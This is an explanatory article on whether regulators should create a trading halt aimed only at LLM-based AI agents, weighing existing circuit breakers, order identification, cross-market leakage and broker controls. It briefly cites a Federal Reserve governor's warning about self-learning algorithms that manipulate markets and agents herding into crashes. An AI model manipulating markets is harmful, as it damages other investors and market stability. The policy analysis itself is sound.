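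In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on the use of AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). It discussed agents on 19 November. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for that month states that agents still appeared to have a limited role in the functions that matter most to the financial system. The committee thought safeguards needed to keep pace as firms gave agents more authority.

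The committee also recognized that agents can together destabilize a market even when each does what its owner wants. Testing each agent separately will not reveal that danger. The committee concluded that firms' own controls would need to evolve and that someone would need to assess whether "system-level safeguards" were adequate. The record contains no mention of a halt for AI trading, so the committee went no further than Breeden had in June.

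A survey by the Bank and the FCA helps explain the caution. Business Quarter reports that 80 percent of the firms giving full answers used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the number of full responses at 105 and notes that the results describe only the firms that took part. Two percent of 105 is about two firms, and they may not be trading firms, since the survey covers financial services in general.

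### Positions outside the Bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter reports that they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Those are mainly tasks for individual firms. The FSB cannot make binding rules, so each country decides whether and how to apply the practices.

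In June 2026, US House Democrats asked the SEC about herding by AI trading agents. Their questions may put pressure on the regulator, but they do not create a halt or any other rule.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, listed similar dangers in November, including herding and self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He also warned that a bank might not be able to confirm that a customer authorized an agent to act on an account.

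The table separates the measures by how far they had got by late November 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US market-wide halts and Limit Up-Limit Down | In force for all orders, including those from AI agents |
| US brokers' order checks and European firms' kill functionality | In force for the firms that the rules cover |
| The FSB's 12 practices | Guidance that binds nobody directly |
| FCA framework for agents' identity and authority | Planned |
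| Simulations by the Bank of England and its partners | Under way |
| Market-wide stop aimed at AI trading | A question in Breeden's speech, with no published design |

### Finding the AI orders

To halt trading only by AI agents, a broker or exchange would need to identify their orders. Robinhood could do this for its customers' agents because they trade from separate accounts. An exchange usually doesn't know how the decision to place an order was made.

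EU rules already require firms to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm, but these marks do not show whether the algorithm uses a language model. It is also hard to define which orders count as AI orders. A language model might choose a share and leave a conventional algorithm to buy it, much as people and algorithms divided the work at Citigroup. It might also write a fixed-rule program in the morning that trades all day without further input from the model. A trader who expected regulators to halt AI orders in a crash would have a strong incentive to describe such a program as ordinary software.

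The FPC wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with companies and other regulators on a framework covering agents' identity and the authority customers give them. Both would help investigators after a crash, even without an AI-only halt. Labelling agents reliably in real time is harder, because an exchange would have to trust information from the traders it might halt.

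### Who would stop trading

Breeden asked about a meltdown caused by faulty AI models, which implies that somebody has to establish the cause. That could take far too long. US officials published their report on the 2010 crash almost five months after it happened, and prosecutors offered a different explanation five years later.

A price threshold would act faster because it does not depend on the cause, but it would then be an ordinary circuit breaker that also stopped AI agents. An official with discretion could react to signs that a threshold misses, such as thousands of agents selling on a story already exposed as false. Officials can also make mistakes under pressure, as the LME's overnight staff did when they disabled the price bands during the nickel crisis.

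The companies that supply the models could cut off access, which would stop many agents at once. They might not know what positions those agents held or which were halfway through a hedge. The FPC notes that recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft showed how a failure at one supplier can affect many firms at once. Agents may therefore need a plan for losing their model even if no government ever orders a cutoff.

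The UK would also have to build more of the system for market-wide halts from scratch than the US would. European exchanges generally pause trading in one share at a time, and no index-based halt stops trading on all of them together.

### Markets that stay open

A halt works poorly if traders can make the same trade elsewhere. In a two-market version of Subrahmanyam's model, a halt applies only to the larger market. Traders who fear a halt move to the smaller market, so volatility falls in the larger one and rises in the smaller one. US exchanges limit this problem by stopping shares, options and index futures together, but they can't halt trading on foreign exchanges or crypto venues, some of which offer contracts that follow share prices.

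Breeden argued that governments should build international cooperation before a crisis, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. That would be especially difficult for crypto, which trades around the clock on exchanges in many countries. Crypto also has no official closing price from which to measure a 7 percent fall. A threshold based on a recent average would have the same weakness as the band around a US share.

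Halting trading on only one exchange could hurt its customers. Suppose one exchange had halted bitcoin trading on 10 October 2025 when the price fell to about $114,000, 7 percent below that day's high, while the others stayed open. Bitcoin would have fallen another 8 percent to its low. A trader on the halted exchange with a position ten times the size of their stake could have lost about 80 percent of the stake without being able to sell. The exchange could suspend liquidations too, but somebody would have to cover the losses if the price did not recover.

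A decentralized market adds a further problem, since a liquidity pool with no built-in pause will keep trading whatever a regulator orders.

### Stopping buyers by mistake

An AI-only halt would remove buying agents as well as selling ones. Suppose AI agents have placed orders to sell 60,000 shares and buy 20,000, while everyone else has placed orders to sell 30,000 and buy 40,000. Sell orders exceed buy orders by 30,000 shares. If the agents were halted, buy orders would exceed sell orders by 10,000 shares, and the price could recover.

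Now suppose the agents want to sell 40,000 shares and buy 60,000, while everyone else wants to sell 50,000 and buy 20,000. Selling exceeds buying by 10,000. Halting the agents would triple that gap to 30,000 and make the fall worse.

An exchange could not tell in advance which case it was in, because the order book shows only some of what agents want to do and not what they will decide a minute later. Test results are also mixed. Gemini sometimes bought more of a falling share, and the agents in Ross and colleagues' market kept the price close to its true value when they had accurate information. Halting trading for everyone avoids removing only one side of the market, but it also stops willing buyers from trading until the market reopens.

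### Whether existing controls are enough

The strongest practical reason to leave the rules alone is that existing halts cover AI agents, and an exchange can impose them without identifying the software or proving that it malfunctioned. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, controls on each agent also helped far more than the exchange pause did, and those controls can act long before an index has fallen 7 percent.

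The threat may also be some way off. Traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but the survey of UK firms partly supports their view. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that at meetings the Bank held in late 2025, most participants from banks and insurers, which would have to bear the cost of detailed AI-specific rules, saw no need for them yet.

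Recent falls in share prices provide another argument against a halt aimed only at AI agents, which would have done nothing about the funds involved. Shares in AI-related companies dropped sharply after the US midterm elections in November 2026, and the FPC found that hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing. In South Korea, it blamed funds that use borrowed money and have to sell as prices fall.

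Existing controls leave gaps where LLM agents might cause trouble. A share that falls 1 percent a minute can lose a large part of its value without triggering a pause, and the S&P 500 may move too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Brokers' limits on single accounts do little to stop many customers from selling at once, and no rule requires retail customers to add the fast path that protected the simulated market. Robinhood's agent accounts grew from nothing to more than 150,000 in about four months, so the low adoption found in one survey may not last.

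An AI-only halt is an awkward way to fill these gaps. A second price band with a fixed reference price would catch slow falls, whoever caused them. Rules could require brokers to give every customer's agent a fast path and to limit the agents' combined selling in each share. Both measures avoid having to identify AI orders across the whole market or prove during a crash that a model is faulty. Neither would stop herding spread across many brokers and countries, so the case for a wider halt would be stronger if simulations or real incidents showed agents overwhelming these controls.

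Regulators have few such incidents to study. The FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. If trading firms have to report when a hard limit stopped hundreds of agents from selling at once, regulators could learn about the danger without waiting for a crash.
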